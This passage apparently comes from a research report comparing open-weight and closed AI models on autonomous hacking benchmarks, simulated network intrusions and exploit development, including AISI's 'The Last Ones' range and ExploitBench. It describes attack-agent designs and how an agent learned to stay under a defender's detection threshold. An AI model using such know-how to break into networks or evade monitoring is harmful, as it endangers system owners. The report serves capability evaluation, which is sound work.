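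| GPT-3.5-Turbo (closed) | 16–50 |
| Llama 3 (open) | 0–33 |
| Professional penetration testers | 75 |

The settings mattered as much as the model. GPT-4-Turbo solved 33 percent of the machines with no help and 66 percent when the framework had it reflect on what it had learned and keep a record. Its best score, 83 percent, required hints about where to look. These percentages are close to multiples of one twelfth, so there were probably 12 machines, each worth about eight percentage points.

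The same research group later tried to close the gap by improving the framework. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) tested five techniques, including retrieval of background documents, a compressed history and reflection on earlier steps. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, rose from 8 to 67 percent, the same score as GPT-4o with guidance. The larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 83 percent.

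The small models' 59-point gain includes the effect of hints, so the techniques alone contributed less. GPT-4o was two years old by then, so matching it is weak evidence about how the small models compare with the closed models of 2026. Still, the experiment shows that much of the early gap on this task came from how researchers ran the small models. Reflection helped most, and the main remaining obstacle was finding the vulnerability rather than exploiting it.

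### Training a small model to plan

Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) fine-tuned Hackphyr, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model, to attack simulated networks. In their simulator, NetSecGame, the agent chooses one of five actions (scan a network, list a machine's services, exploit a service, search for data or copy data out) and names the target. It doesn't write commands, so it avoids the problem that caused Llama 2 to fail. Every valid action succeeds, so the game mainly tests planning.

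The agent starts with control of one computer and must find certain data and copy it to its own server. This takes at least five steps in the first two networks and eight in the third, which has three subnets (separate sections of a network). The three-subnet network has a firewall between the starting point and the target. The table gives the share of games won. The last column adds an automatic defender that can end the game when the agent's behavior looks suspicious:

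| Agent | Small network | Larger network | Three subnets | Three subnets, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 100 | 100 | 82 | 36 |
| Hackphyr (open, fine-tuned) | 94 | 89 | 50 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 50 | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| Random choices | 41 | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B (open, Hackphyr before fine-tuning) | 30 | 24 | 2 | 1 |

Without a defender, Zephyr-7B did worse than an agent that picked actions at random, partly because it often proposed actions that the game doesn't allow. After fine-tuning, it was 6 points behind GPT-4 on the small network, 11 on the larger one and 32 on the one with three subnets. The gap may have grown because the chain was longer or because the third network was least like the training examples, but the experiment can't separate these two effects.

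Hackphyr also learned its strategy from GPT-4, the model it was meant to match. Its training data contain about 1,600 questions and answers. Most were written by closed models and cover the rules and valid actions. The other 113 show good moves from GPT-4's games on the small network. When Rigaki and colleagues left out these 113 examples, the resulting model won none of its 150 games on the larger network. When they kept them but left out the questions about valid actions, it won 85 percent.

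The size of the gap on the three subnets is uncertain. Rigaki and colleagues report running 150 games per model, but GPT-4's win rate of 82.35 percent isn't a whole number of wins out of 150. It would fit 14 wins in 17 games, so the sample may have been much smaller.

Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open-weight model, did reasonably well without special training on another simulated intrusion, in *DefenderBench* (2025). Its winning rate was 44 percent, almost level with GPT-4-turbo's 47 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 100 percent. Two much smaller open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, each had a winning rate of 8 percent.

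### When software carries out the attack

Incalmo applies the same division of labor to more realistic networks, with the model deciding what to do next and conventional software carrying it out. Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and counted a network as a success if the agent got hold of at least one key machine or data set in five attempts. Their best command-line agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 3 of the 40, while Incalmo succeeded on 37 with the same model. By the definition used here, the framework contributed 85 percentage points, one of the largest contributions in this literature.

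The command-line agents failed mostly because they chose the wrong tasks. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of their tasks were irrelevant to the goal, and they often carried out the relevant ones incorrectly. PentestGPT, with a researcher typing in its commands, gave up after at most six.

In Incalmo, the model writes short programs that call five high-level tasks: scan, move to another machine, gain higher rights, search for information and copy data out. Software chooses the exploit and runs the commands. A database records what the agent has found, and another service works out possible routes to a target. On the network modelled on Equifax, Claude first broke into a web server that gave it no route further into the network. It then broke into the other web server, found the passwords there and moved on to the databases. Incalmo can copy the data from all 48 databases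 in 54 minutes.

Singer and colleagues tested which parts mattered, and their results show that most of the attacking skill is in the software. When they replaced the five tasks with 19 low-level ones, none of the ten models they tried succeeded on any of ten networks. Without access to the database and route finder, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. When agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced the software behind all five tasks, the system failed on all three networks they tried.

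This made the choice of model much less important. Each of the ten models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks, but all ten models were closed. Singer and colleagues also tried open-weight models but published no scores for them. They write that DeepSeek and Llama 3 didn't follow instructions and couldn't run shell commands correctly, and that only closed models gave meaningful results.

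The remark about shell commands is about the command-line agents, which need the skill that Incalmo leaves to software. The success of the small closed models suggests that a good open-weight model could do the planning in Incalmo, but the paper reports no test of this, and it is unclear whether Singer and colleagues ran one. Planning isn't trivial, though. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model didn't seem to understand that a scan from inside a network can find machines that a scan from outside can't.

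Open-weight models fine-tuned for security are rare in such experiments. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of the field, their developers usually don't publish them, and the published ones lack abilities such as tool calling. The review also describes a 2025 prototype that attacked a realistic Microsoft company network, using a task tree and a separate agent to carry out the tasks. It found that models had enough knowledge for autonomous hacking but their results varied from run to run.

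### "The Last Ones"

The best evidence on the gap in 2026 comes from "The Last Ones", an AISI cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, 40 times the limit for one attempt at AISI's narrow tasks. The score is the average number of steps completed.

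GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, matching Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released just under seven months earlier. On average it used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the strongest closed models in cyber tests. DeepSeek's lag on the range is therefore more than seven months, compared with five months on the narrow tasks.

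Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, went further. AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it, and it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of ten runs.

The averages are better evidence than the number of completed runs. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, and seven successes with a rate from 35 to 93 percent. These ranges overlap, but the difference of 11.5 steps between the averages is large.

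Runs with the open-weight models cost less. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed.

One Opus run costs as much as 71 DeepSeek runs, but extra runs help only if the failures are partly due to chance. If DeepSeek can't do one of the steps, all 71 runs will stop at that step.

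### Why the lag looks longer on a range

A long chain magnifies differences in reliability. Suppose that every step succeeds with the same probability p and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

An average of 11 steps corresponds to a per-step success rate of about 92 percent, 17 steps to 96 percent and 28.5 steps to 99 percent. Models with those success rates would look nearly equal on separate tasks. This is only an illustration, since real steps aren't equally hard and an agent can retry a step.

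Magnification explains the wide gap in steps but not a longer lag in months, because older closed models face the same chain as new open-weight ones. If GLM-5.2 were exactly as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would get as far on average, and its lag on the range would also be four months.

Part of the longer lag on the range may come from how it is measured. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on the range. Anthropic released those two models three months apart, so matching the earlier one lengthens the lag from four months to nearly seven. Because the range is a chain of steps, getting stuck on one step can cause that difference. If GLM-5.2 had got past the point where it stalled, it might have matched Opus 4.6 on both tests.

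The other possibility is that open-weight models are weaker at something that only a long attack requires, such as keeping to a plan or using a discovery made much earlier. AISI cautions that its results can't settle this. A model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for one step, or because it can't sustain a long attack. Starting some runs at the step where a model stalled, with all the earlier work done for it, would help to tell which. If the model then completed the step easily, the problem was probably the length of the attack.

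AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges, although results on its other ranges were broadly consistent. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result is harder to explain as an accident of measurement than GLM-5.2's, because DeepSeek's model fell behind even a closed model that wasn't at the frontier. Its low score fits the idea that some open-weight models handle long attacks worse than their results on narrow tasks suggest.

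### Kimi K3 and exploit development

Length can't fully explain Kimi K3's gap, because the model was also far behind on a test without a network. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into a working exploit and gets credit for reaching milestones. The last milestone is running the attacker's code on the target.

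The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores as 76.2 percent for the leading American models, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The leading American models reached the last milestone on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 didn't reach it on any. A skill gap this large could also limit a model on a cyber range, though "The Last Ones" may not require exploits as difficult as these.

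CAISI calls the assessment preliminary. It estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. The American models ran without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits or attacking the simulated network. As with DeepSeek's models in 2025, the gap in practice could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

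The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, may explain the weak exploit scores. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would teach a model much about programming but little about exploits.

This would fit a model that does well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits, but a model that Moonshot had trained entirely on its own data, with few examples of exploits, would show the same pattern. The assessment measured what Kimi K3 can do and contains no evidence about its training data.

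### What happens when someone defends the network

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize agents for actions that would set off alarms. It was also built with a route to the target, which a real network may not have. Singer and colleagues also left out defenders, and Xu and colleagues switched off the antivirus software. CAISI therefore limits its conclusion about Kimi K3 to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where someone has already given the model initial access.

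Hackphyr's simulator, unlike the others, has a defender, though a simple one. The defender can end a game when the agent repeats an action too often or scans too many times in a row. With the defender present, GPT-4's win rate on the three subnets fell from 82 to 36 percent, and Hackphyr's fell from 50 to 23 percent. The gap shrank from 32 to 13 points, but mainly because both agents lost more than half of their wins.

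None of the prompts told the models to avoid detection, and GPT-4 sometimes scanned one machine after another, which can trigger the defender. A simple learning program that had practised against the defender for 50,000 games won 78 percent of its games on the small network, compared with 60 percent for Hackphyr and 83 percent for GPT-4. It won none on the three subnets. An agent can therefore learn to stay under a fixed threshold, but that skill may not carry over to another network.

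Real defenders would probably widen the gap on "The Last Ones", because each failed attempt in a monitored network gives them another chance to notice the intruder and shut it out. A model that finishes one run in ten would need about ten attempts on average to succeed, while one that finishes seven in ten would usually succeed on the first or second.
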